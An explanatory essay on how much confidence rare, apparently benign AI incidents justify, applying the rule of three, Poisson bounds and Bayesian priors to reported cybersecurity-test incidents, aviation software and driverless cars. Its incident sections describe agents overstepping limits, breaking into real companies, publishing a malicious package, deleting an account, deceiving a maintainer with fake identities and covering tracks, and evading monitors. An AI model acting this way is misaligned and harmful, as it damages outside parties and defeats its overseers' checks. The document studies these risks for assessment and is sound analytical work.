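# How much confidence a handful of benign AI incidents can justify

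## What is a benign AI incident, and what do people infer from it?

AI companies now run their language models as agents, which work on a task for hours, running commands, opening web pages and writing code without a person approving each step. Agents sometimes do things nobody intended. A developer may find a few such cases among a very large number of uneventful ones and judge that each did little damage or had an innocent explanation. Such a record looks reassuring, but how much confidence it justifies depends partly on the statistics of rare events and partly on how people find and interpret the cases.

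The main example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In July 2026 it reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet and broke into an outside organisation's real systems. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, a single run that the first search had missed, bringing the total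 to seven runs.

In four of the seven runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After a long, unsuccessful attack on the intended target, it came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and broke in. Across the four runs, the model took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In one run it also deleted a user's account.

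A document in Claude Mythos 5's exercise indicated that someone at the fictional company would install a software package that did not yet exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public site where most programmers get Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to get into the company's database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described all of this as a simulation.

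An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets to find another and broke into the systems of an unrelated company, but stopped once it recognised that the company was real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally knocked out its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but the quit command did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

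### Runs, incidents, rates and dispositions

A *run*, or trial, is one occasion on which an AI system receives a task and could misbehave; n is the number of runs. An *incident* is a recorded case in which the system acted in a way its developers or users did not intend; k is the number of incidents. Anthropic treated the four Opus 4.7 runs, which all hit the same company, as one incident, so k for the July review is 3 counting incidents and 6 counting affected runs.

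The *incident rate*, p, is the long-run frequency of a stated kind of incident per run. Nobody observes p directly. Anthropic observed 6 affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which is an estimate of p for one kind of event in one kind of test.

A case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows why the words "stated kind" matter. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July 2026, across seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026); the tenth was among 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate of about one in twelve is much higher than one in 23,500, but the two figures do not conflict, because AISI deliberately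 gave its agents internet access and counted a wider range of actions than successful break-ins.

A *disposition* is what a model would do, and how often, in a given kind of situation, whether or not that situation has arisen. A glass can be fragile without ever having fallen. After the research model stopped its attack, Anthropic replayed the run many times from the point at which the model had recognised the real company, letting it take up to ten further actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of the replays, though it might have stopped later in some of the others. Even so, anyone who knew only the original run would have greatly overestimated the model's disposition to stop.

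### Harmless results and innocent causes

An AI incident can be benign in two senses. It is *benign in outcome* if it did little or no harm. It is *benign in motive* if it resulted from error, a faulty set-up or narrow pursuit of the assigned task, with no aim to harm, deceive or escape oversight. An incident that does reflect such an aim is *malign*. "Motive" here means what the model's actions were directed at, as far as investigators can tell from those actions and the reasoning the model wrote while working.

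An AI incident can have a benign motive without a benign outcome, or the reverse. On Anthropic's first reading, the motive in the Opus 4.7 incident was benign because the model mistook a real company for part of its assigned exercise. The outcome was not benign, since the company's user data was copied and an account was deleted.

In AISI's most serious case, by contrast, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no real-world harm, but AISI (2026) still called the case serious when it returned to it in October. On the definition above, the incident does not count as benign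 in motive, because a plan to deceive someone is an aim to deceive even when it serves a further goal. This holds even though AISI described the deception as a by-product of the agent's effort to solve the challenge. It would not hold if it turned out that the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, and AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Milder incidents can be hard to classify too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-reading tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. An agent that works around a limit to finish its job is not trying to hurt anyone, but it has not simply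 made a mistake either. Anthropic makes roughly this distinction in a risk assessment of its models, where it excludes "honest mistakes" from its threat model but includes harm that follows from a misaligned action, whether or not the model intended the harm. An incident that is "benign in motive" could fall into either category, because the phrase covers both honest mistakes and reckless acts. In September, Anthropic revised its first judgement of these incidents and found recklessness, among other faults.

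### Two inferences

From a record of this sort people tend to draw two conclusions, often in the same breath.

The *rarity inference* is that serious events are rare because there were few of them in many runs. The raw numbers make this inference easy to draw. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, set four models against 481 million transcripts in the headline. Anthropic searched this wider set of transcripts after finding the fourth incident, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking exercises, so it would be a mistake to treat four divided by 481 million as a rate.

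People make the *innocence inference* when they conclude that a model has no harmful disposition because the incidents that occurred had innocent causes. Anthropic came close to this in July, when it judged the three incidents to be more a failure of test set-up and operations than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's reliability in acting as its developers intend. It reported no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and expressed "cautious optimism", but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

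Anthropic takes a more guarded version of the same step in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It argues, among other things, that experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that the current ones have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It gives three further arguments for this conclusion, two about how training shapes models and one from direct testing. In its assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic likewise acknowledged that the model took misaligned actions while trying to complete difficult tasks, but doubted that it had dangerous coherent goals. Researchers at AISI are warier of innocent explanations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes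 the situation as a simulation.

The rarity inference is about p, whereas the innocence inference starts from the *malign share*, q, the fraction of incidents that are malign. Malign incidents occur at a rate of p × q per run, and neither factor determines the other. Suppose one developer's agents cause an incident in one of every hundred runs, and one in a thousand of those incidents is malign. Another developer's agents cause an incident in only one of every 100,000 runs, but every incident is malign. Both developers have one malign incident per 100,000 runs, although the first has 1,000 times as many incidents per run, nearly all of them benign.

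There is also far more evidence about p than about q. All 141,006 runs bear on p, but only the incidents bear on q, and there were three of them, or four with the later discovery. If a developer reviewed ten times as many runs and the extra runs contained no incidents, the developer would learn much more about p but almost nothing more about q.

We could know q exactly and still not know what the model is disposed to do, because q describes only incidents in the situations that came up. The seven runs were all hacking exercises with a faulty set-up, so they do not establish what the same models would do with a company's accounts or with the code of their own successors. AISI likewise noted of its own case that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

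### The probability the argument needs

Trials are *independent* when the result of one does not change the chances in another. If each of two independent runs has a 1 in 100 chance of an incident, the chance of an incident in both is 1 in 10,000. Two runs that share a hidden fault in their set-up may not be independent, because what goes wrong in one is more likely to go wrong in the other.

For n independent runs with the same incident rate p, the *binomial distribution* gives the probability of exactly k incidents:

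P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence with k incidents in it, and the bracket gives the number of such sequences. If a model's true incident rate is one in 10,000, then in 10,000 runs the chance of no incidents is 37 per cent, of exactly one also 37 per cent, of two 18 per cent, and of three or more 8 per cent. Two developers could test the same model and, through luck alone, one could see no incidents and the other three.

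When n is large and p small, the *Poisson distribution* gives almost the same answers with less work. It needs only the expected number of incidents, μ, which is n × p:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

It also suits cases with no separate runs to count, only hours or months of operation. In those cases, μ is the rate per unit of exposure, λ, multiplied by the amount of exposure. If break-ins of the kind Anthropic found had a true rate of one in 50,000 runs, 141,006 runs would produce 2.8 on average. There would be a 22 per cent chance of exactly three and about a 6 per cent chance of none.

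Both formulas use a known rate to calculate the probability of a record. In practice we have the record and want the rate. A common tool for this is the *95% upper bound*, the largest rate still compatible with the record at that standard. Suppose 100 runs produce no incident. If the true rate were 3 per cent, a clean record would still occur about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048). It would occur less often at higher rates, so the bound is about 3 per cent. The 95 per cent describes the method. If we calculated bounds this way for many records, the true rate would be at or below the bound at least 95 per cent of the time. This does not mean that this model has a 95 per cent chance of a rate below 3 per cent, and the bound is not a best guess at the rate.

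The same arithmetic works for q, with incidents in place of runs. If all three July incidents were benign in motive and can be treated as independent draws, the 95% upper bound on the malign share is 63%.

Stating directly how probable a given rate is requires *Bayesian* probability, which measures degree of belief. The calculation starts from a *prior*, the probabilities assigned to the possible rates before looking at the record, and reweights each by how probable the record would be at that rate. Suppose that a model's rate can only be 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and that 100 runs pass without an incident. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the higher one a probability of 0.7 per cent, while someone who was 99 per cent sure of the higher rate should still give it 39 per cent. The upper bound is 3 per cent for both of them, because its calculation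 doesn't use a prior.

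## How rare can serious misbehaviour be said to be when none, or only a few cases, have been seen?

A model that has completed 10,000 runs without serious misbehaviour may still misbehave in the next one, so a clean record cannot show that the rate is zero. It can, however, put an upper bound on the rate. For 100 clean runs the 95% upper bound was about 3%, and a little algebra extends this result to any number of runs.

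If the incident rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all pass without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Rounding 2.996 up to 3 leaves

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000. *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) brought the rule to a medical audience. It dealt with "zero numerators", meaning results such as no deaths in 40 operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons to apply the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who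 has done 50 operations without a particular complication can rule out only a risk above about 6 per cent.

The shortcut works well for more than about 30 trials. At 30, the exact equation gives 9.5 per cent and the shortcut gives 10. With very few trials, the shortcut is inaccurate. For the three July incidents, it would put the limit on the malign share at 100 per cent instead of 63. The numerator of 3 is for 95 per cent confidence. It is 2.3 for 90 per cent and 4.6 for 99 per cent.

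If the true rate were at the upper bound, another n runs would produce three incidents on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. So a clean record cannot by itself rule out incidents in the next n runs.

### When a few incidents have occurred

The usual margin of error, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, is not useful for counts this small. With no incidents, the standard error comes out as zero, as if the rate were certainly zero. With three, the bottom of the range falls below zero, which is impossible for a rate. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper on clinical studies, notes that the common approximate methods do not work at all when no patient has had an adverse event.

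An exact method uses the Poisson distribution directly. It looks for the expected count, μ, at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing k incidents or fewer:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μᵏ/k!) = 0.05

When k = 0, only the 1 remains inside the bracket and μ is 3.00, which is the rule of three again. For larger k, a computer finds μ by trial and error. Dividing μ by the number of runs gives an upper bound on the rate.

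| Incidents seen (k) | Upper limit on the expected count | Upper bound on the rate in 141,006 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 3.4 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.5 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 5.5 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 6.5 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 7.5 in 100,000 |

The first incident raises the limit by 58 per cent, from 3.00 to 4.74. A developer's first serious incident may change how everyone sees a model, but it changes the upper limit on the rate much less, because the clean record before it was already consistent with a rate high enough to produce one.

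For the three incidents in Anthropic's July review, the best single estimate of the rate is 2.1 in 100,000, and the 95% upper bound is 5.5 in 100,000. A two-sided interval adds a lower limit, below which three or more incidents would be too unlikely. It also splits the 5 per cent error between the two ends, which raises the upper limit slightly. The expected counts at the two limits are 0.62 and 8.77, or about 0.44 and 6.2 in 100,000. The upper limit is 14 times the lower, even though Anthropic reviewed a very large number of runs. For the same number of incidents, more runs would lower both limits but leave the ratio between them unchanged.

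A deliberate attempt by a model to escape its test environment would have been worse than the three incidents, but none of them involved one, and Anthropic described none in the other runs. If its review would have caught any such attempt, zero cases in 141,006 runs give an upper bound of 2.1 in 100,000 on the rate of attempts. The best estimate for the break-ins, which happened three times, is also 2.1 in 100,000. The review is therefore compatible with deliberate escape attempts being as common, in the long run, as the break-ins appear to be.

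### Planning a test

Engineers who have to demonstrate that a product is reliable usually work in the other direction. They choose the reliability they want to show, then calculate how large a test they need. *Reliability*, R, is the probability that a single run passes without a failure, so it equals 1 − p. C is the confidence they require. If the test allows no failures, C = 1 − Rⁿ, and rearranging this gives the *success-run formula*:

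n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing 95 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence requires 59 runs without a failure, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) is 58.4. At the same confidence, 99 per cent reliability requires 299 such runs and 99.9 per cent requires 2,995. Showing a failure rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many runs.

A claim of this kind has to state both the reliability and the confidence level, because high reliability can be shown with few runs if the confidence level is low. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, used the formula to work out how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence when it tests components. At that level, 14 runs without a failure are enough to show 95 per cent reliability.

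A test can also allow some failures, but it then needs more runs. At 95 per cent confidence, showing 95 per cent reliability takes 93 runs with one failure allowed, 124 with two and 153 with three. The first allowed failure adds 34 runs, the second 31 and the third 29. For 99 per cent reliability the totals are 473, 628 and 773, so the first allowed failure adds 174 runs to the 299 needed when none is allowed.

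The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures beforehand. A developer might plan 59 runs with no failures allowed, see one failure, and then extend the test to 93 runs, where one failure is allowed. A model that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing at 59 runs and a further 2.6 per cent chance of passing at 93. The developer would report 95 per cent confidence, but such a model would pass 7.5 per cent of the time, and every further extension would raise that figure.

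An AI developer that tests a model in 300 different scenarios and sees no failures has shown, at best, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. That may be good enough for minor faults, such as badly formatted answers, but not for sabotage.

### From testing to use

A model in wide use may complete far more runs than any developer can test. Suppose that 10 million test runs produce no serious incident. That would be a large test. For comparison, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier automated scan had flagged in Anthropic's wider search for incidents. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of serious incidents is 3 in 10 million. At that rate, a billion runs would produce about 300 serious incidents.

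More generally, n clean test runs are compatible with up to about 3 × m / n incidents in m runs of real use. To bring that number down to one, the developer would need three times as many test runs as the model will ever perform for its users. Testing would then give the model more chances to misbehave than real use would, so any misbehaviour would most likely occur during the test.

How much this matters depends on the kind of incident. Three hundred agents using a link-shortening service to get round a reading limit would be a nuisance, but three hundred publishing malicious software would be a serious problem. Some imaginable events would be unacceptable even once in a billion runs. The developer needs to show a lower rate for more harmful events, so a test that finds no cases provides less of the evidence needed.

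### Software on which lives depend

Aerospace engineers faced this difficulty long before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a typical requirement for such software, that the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission be no more than one in a billion. Software that barely meets this requirement fails on average once every 10 billion hours.

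The two NASA researchers calculated that a tester running one copy of the software continuously would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for a single failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Because one failure is too few to judge by, they worked out a test that runs until three failures have occurred, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. This test has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting good software and a chance of about 1 per cent of accepting software that fails ten times too often. The rule of three gives the same length for a test without failures, because 3 divided by a failure rate of one in 10 billion per hour is 30 billion hours, or 342 years shared among 10,000 copies.

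Developers also fix the cause of each failure, so the software improves. Engineers have built *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from the improvement so far to predict how reliable the corrected software will be. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. One still failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed the first bug, but on fewer than one in 1,000 after they removed six. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

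An AI developer that repairs a faulty test environment or retrains a model has good reason to expect fewer incidents, but it cannot confirm a very low new rate any faster than it could have confirmed the old one. The earlier runs are also weaker evidence about the new rate, because they tested a different system.

Redundancy can justify a claim of a very low failure rate only if the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails only when at least two of them fail together. If the failures are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives a joint failure rate of about 3 in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of the same program and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing also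 can't establish independence at rates this low. By the rule of three, a year without a joint failure gives an upper bound of about 3.4 in 10,000 hours, more than 10,000 times the rate the designers want to claim.

A similar calculation can lead AI developers to underestimate how often misbehaviour goes unnoticed, because a model and its monitor may fail for the same reason. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs and the monitor misses one case in 1,000, unnoticed misbehaviour should occur once in 10 million runs, but only if the two fail independently. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them, too, to conclude that the environment was a simulation.

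Butler and Finelli did find one favourable case, in which a system receives few inputs in service and testers can run each input quickly. A short test can then cover a long period of service. A system that handles one input a day, with tests that take a tenth of a second each, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million. A popular AI model is at the opposite extreme, because it receives a great many tasks in service and a single test can be slow. Each of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

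They concluded that engineers must either accept a more modest reliability target or stop relying on experiment alone to demonstrate it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise judged that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, writing for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, which learn and operate in public, by treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is again 3 divided by the rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

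The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises the limit on the expected count to 4.74 and the required distance to about 435 million miles. The assessor's starting beliefs can also change the distance. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) replaced the 275 million miles with 69 million for an assessor already 90 per cent confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and with 476 million for one who was only 10 per cent confident.

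Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20 per cent, and how far to show that it was 20 per cent lower than the human rate. At 95 per cent confidence, both take far more miles for deaths than for more common events.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
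|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires so many miles because a precise estimate depends on observing enough failures, and safe cars produce few of them. Measuring any rare rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 events. For deaths, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. The third row requires even more miles because the two rates are close together and the test must have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, the distance would be 215 billion miles.

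The same calculation applies to Anthropic's July figure. To know the rate of such break-ins to within 20 per cent, Anthropic would need about 96 incidents instead of three. At the observed rate, that would take about 4.5 million runs in total and involve 93 further attacks on real organisations, a harm that the added precision would not justify. Anthropic has since rightly changed its test environments to prevent such attacks, so the original rate will stay poorly known.

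### What the driving record has shown since

When Kalra and Paddock published their calculation, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which is nearly the distance in their first example.

The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The second figure means about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Anthropic's July review also had three incidents, but Waymo's three support a firm conclusion because the upper limit on the expected count for three events, 7.75, is far below 58. Waymo could compare its cars with a known human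 rate, but developers of AI agents have no comparable rate for breaking into a stranger's systems during a training exercise. For the worst kinds of misbehaviour, they may also want a rate far lower than any human benchmark.

Waymo's researchers found an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes at 7.1 million miles, according to the summary of earlier work in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Kalra and Paddock's figure for injuries was 161 million miles because they assumed an improvement of only 20 per cent, and a much larger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect.

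An outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, supports the same conclusion. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the sort that people would normally report to the police. The results varied by city, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers. The researchers could calculate these rates only for Waymo, because a crash rate requires a count of miles and the other companies did not publish their driverless mileage.

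Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 95 per cent standard. Waymo's evidence about deaths comes partly from simulations that replay real fatal crashes with its software in place of one of the drivers.

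The driving record supports both parts of Kalra and Paddock's analysis. Operating experience can establish a large improvement in events that happen fairly often, but it is much less effective for the rarest and most serious ones. Similarly, an AI developer can learn a good deal from ordinary use about how often its agents overstep a minor limit, long before it can estimate precisely how often they attempt sabotage.

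### What the bounds take for granted

These bounds all assume that the trials are independent and share a single rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept this as a workable approximation for many driving scenarios, but point out that a significant software update or a move to a new environment can change the rate. Waymo pools the miles from successive software versions because splitting them would leave too few for each. Anthropic's July review also covered more than one model.

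The runs must also be representative of the use the bound is applied to, and every incident must be detected. Anthropic left its first search to an AI agent because there were so many transcripts, which is how it missed the fourth incident.

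## How much does the answer depend on what was believed beforehand?

Assessors with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same clean record, as the earlier example with two possible rates showed. How much their conclusions differ depends on the number of runs and incidents, and on how much each assessor claimed to know beforehand.

### Updating a rate

In reality p could be anything from 0 to 1, not just one of two values, so the prior has to be a curve that spreads probability over the whole range. Statisticians often take this curve from the *Beta* family, because updating it needs only addition. A Beta curve has two settings, a and b, and its height at rate p is proportional to

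p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The probability of k incidents in n runs is proportional to pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two gives another Beta curve, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. The average of the new curve is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

This is both the expected rate and the probability of an incident in the next run. In effect, the assessor adds an imaginary earlier record of *a* incidents and *b* uneventful runs to the real one.

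Someone with no idea what to expect might set both a and b to 1. The curve is then flat, and every rate is equally likely. After k incidents in n runs, the expected rate is (k + 1) / (n + 2), or 1 / (n + 2) if all the runs were clean. This is the *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced when he calculated the chance that the sun would rise the next day. The *Jeffreys prior*, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, sets a and b to ½, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. After n clean runs it gives 0.5 / (n + 1), about half of Laplace's figure.

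The table applies both priors to the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review, first for a kind of event that never occurred and then for one that occurred three times. The third row uses the prior of an assessor who thinks evidence from elsewhere is worth a million clean runs (a = 1, b = 1,000,000). All figures are incidents per 100,000 runs, and the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below each limit, given that row's prior.

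| Prior | No incidents: expected rate | No incidents: 95% limit | Three incidents: expected rate | Three incidents: 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (Laplace) | 0.71 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Jeffreys | 0.35 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Worth a million clean runs | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

With no incidents, the flat prior gives an expected rate twice as high as the Jeffreys prior does. With three incidents the gap falls to 14 per cent, and with 96 it would be about half of one per cent. The third assessor's figures are about one-eighth of those from the flat prior in every column, because the imaginary record is seven times as long as the real one.

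The limits from the flat prior are the same as the classical upper bounds for these runs. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that among the common priors meant to express a lack of information, only the flat prior (also called Laplace's) and one other agree with the rule of three. So anyone who reads a classical bound as "the rate is 95 per cent likely to be below this" has in effect adopted the flat prior. That prior is hardly neutral, because before any runs it gives a 99 per cent chance that the model misbehaves at a rate above 1 in 100, which few people would believe about sabotage by a commercial model.

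### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used a flat prior to ask how long software that has never failed will go on working. They measured operation in hours, with an unknown failure rate of λ per hour. At a given rate, the chance of running for time t without a failure is e^(−λt). If every positive rate is equally likely beforehand, the updated curve for λ has the same shape, and scaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives

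t × e^(−λt)

The chance of surviving a further time s at a given rate is e^(−λs). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives

∫₀^∞ e^(−λs) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half. Software that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running another year without failing, and a one in ten chance of running nine more.

The same reasoning applies to separate runs. If Anthropic's July review would have caught any deliberate escape attempt, and it found none, a flat prior gives an even chance of at least one attempt in the next 141,007 runs. The chance of no attempts stays above 95 per cent for only about the next 7,400 runs.

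Littlewood and Strigini admitted that a flat prior was unrealistic. They had first tried to represent complete ignorance with a prior that adds almost no information to the record, which is reasonable when there are failures to count. With no failures, the area under the updated curve is infinite, so the curve cannot be used for prediction. A Jeffreys prior for the failure rate λ avoids this problem, and it raises the chance of lasting as long again without failure from 50 per cent under the flat prior to 71 per cent. With either prior, feasible tests still fall short of the requirements for critical software. Under the flat prior, a system would need a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

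A more confident assessor can start from a stronger prior, but nearly all the final confidence then comes from that prior. Suppose software must have an even chance of lasting a million hours to be accepted, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated which priors would justify accepting it. In one of their examples, the assessor must give the software a 45.8 per cent chance of lasting a million hours before the test, so the test adds only about four percentage points. In another, the assessor must start at 49.9 per cent, and the test adds only a tenth of a point.

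Like Butler and Finelli, they concluded that nobody could validate very high dependability in complex software with the methods of the time. They argued that better mathematics would not help because there was too little evidence. Engineers might build such a system but would not know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time. One way to avoid the problem was to design the wider system so that no single piece of software had to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

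Readers later thought the two had set a fixed limit of about this size. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at the paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied that they had never set one, and that what anyone can justifiably claim depends on the system and the evidence about it. They still thought the paper's basic message was right, and noted that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

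### Stating only part of a prior

An assessor who specifies a complete prior has to judge questions that no evidence bears on, such as whether a rate of 2 in 10,000 is likelier than 3 in 10,000. When there are few incidents, these invented details can determine the result. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which researchers at City, University of London, have developed over about the past 15 years, avoids this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can support, then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

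Suppose an assessor assigns probability θ (theta) to the rate being exactly zero and has no view on how to spread the remaining 1 − θ across other rates. Some evidence directly supports a rate of zero. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that careful design and checking can raise confidence that a program has no faults, and a program without faults never fails. The counterpart for an AI model would be the possibility that it has no disposition to attempt, say, deliberate sabotage.

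The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after n clean runs, that p is no higher than some value p₀. The least favourable prior puts all of the remaining prior probability, 1 − θ, just above p₀, because those rates make a clean record more likely than any others at which the claim is false. Putting any of it below p₀ would support the claim. Putting it far above p₀ would also help, because a clean record would be so unlikely at those rates that observing one would rule them out.

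Only two rates are now left to compare. A clean record is certain if the rate is zero and has a probability of (1 − p₀)ⁿ if the rate is just above p₀. Confidence that p is at most p₀ is therefore at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ)

If p₀ is 1 in 10,000 and there are 30,000 clean runs, (1 − p₀)ⁿ is 0.0498. With a prior θ of 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0498), or about 95 per cent. With a θ of 0.1, it gives 69 per cent. The classical 95 per cent upper bound is 1 in 10,000 in both cases.

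An assessor who starts with a θ of 0.1 needs about 51,000 clean runs to reach 95 per cent confidence. One who starts at 0.9 needs about 7,500, and one who starts at 0.01 needs 75,000. Large disagreements about θ therefore make a fairly modest difference to the length of the test, unless someone sets θ to zero. In that case the formula gives no confidence however many clean runs there are, because the assessor has not ruled out a rate just above p₀.

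Zhao and colleagues used a more general version for driverless cars. Their assessor assigns probability θ to the rate being at or below an engineering target, instead of exactly zero. A clean record of any length then cannot support a claim stricter than the target, because the assessor's stated beliefs don't distinguish a rate just below the target from a much lower one.

They also warn that no single prior is the least favourable for every question. In the example with θ at 0.5, the prior that is worst for the claim about p₀ gives an expected 4.7 incidents in the next million runs. The prior that gives the largest expected number of incidents puts the remaining probability at a lower rate, about 4.3 in 100,000, and gives 9.3. An assessor who reused the first prior for the second question, thinking it cautious, would understate the expected number by about half.

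### After a single incident

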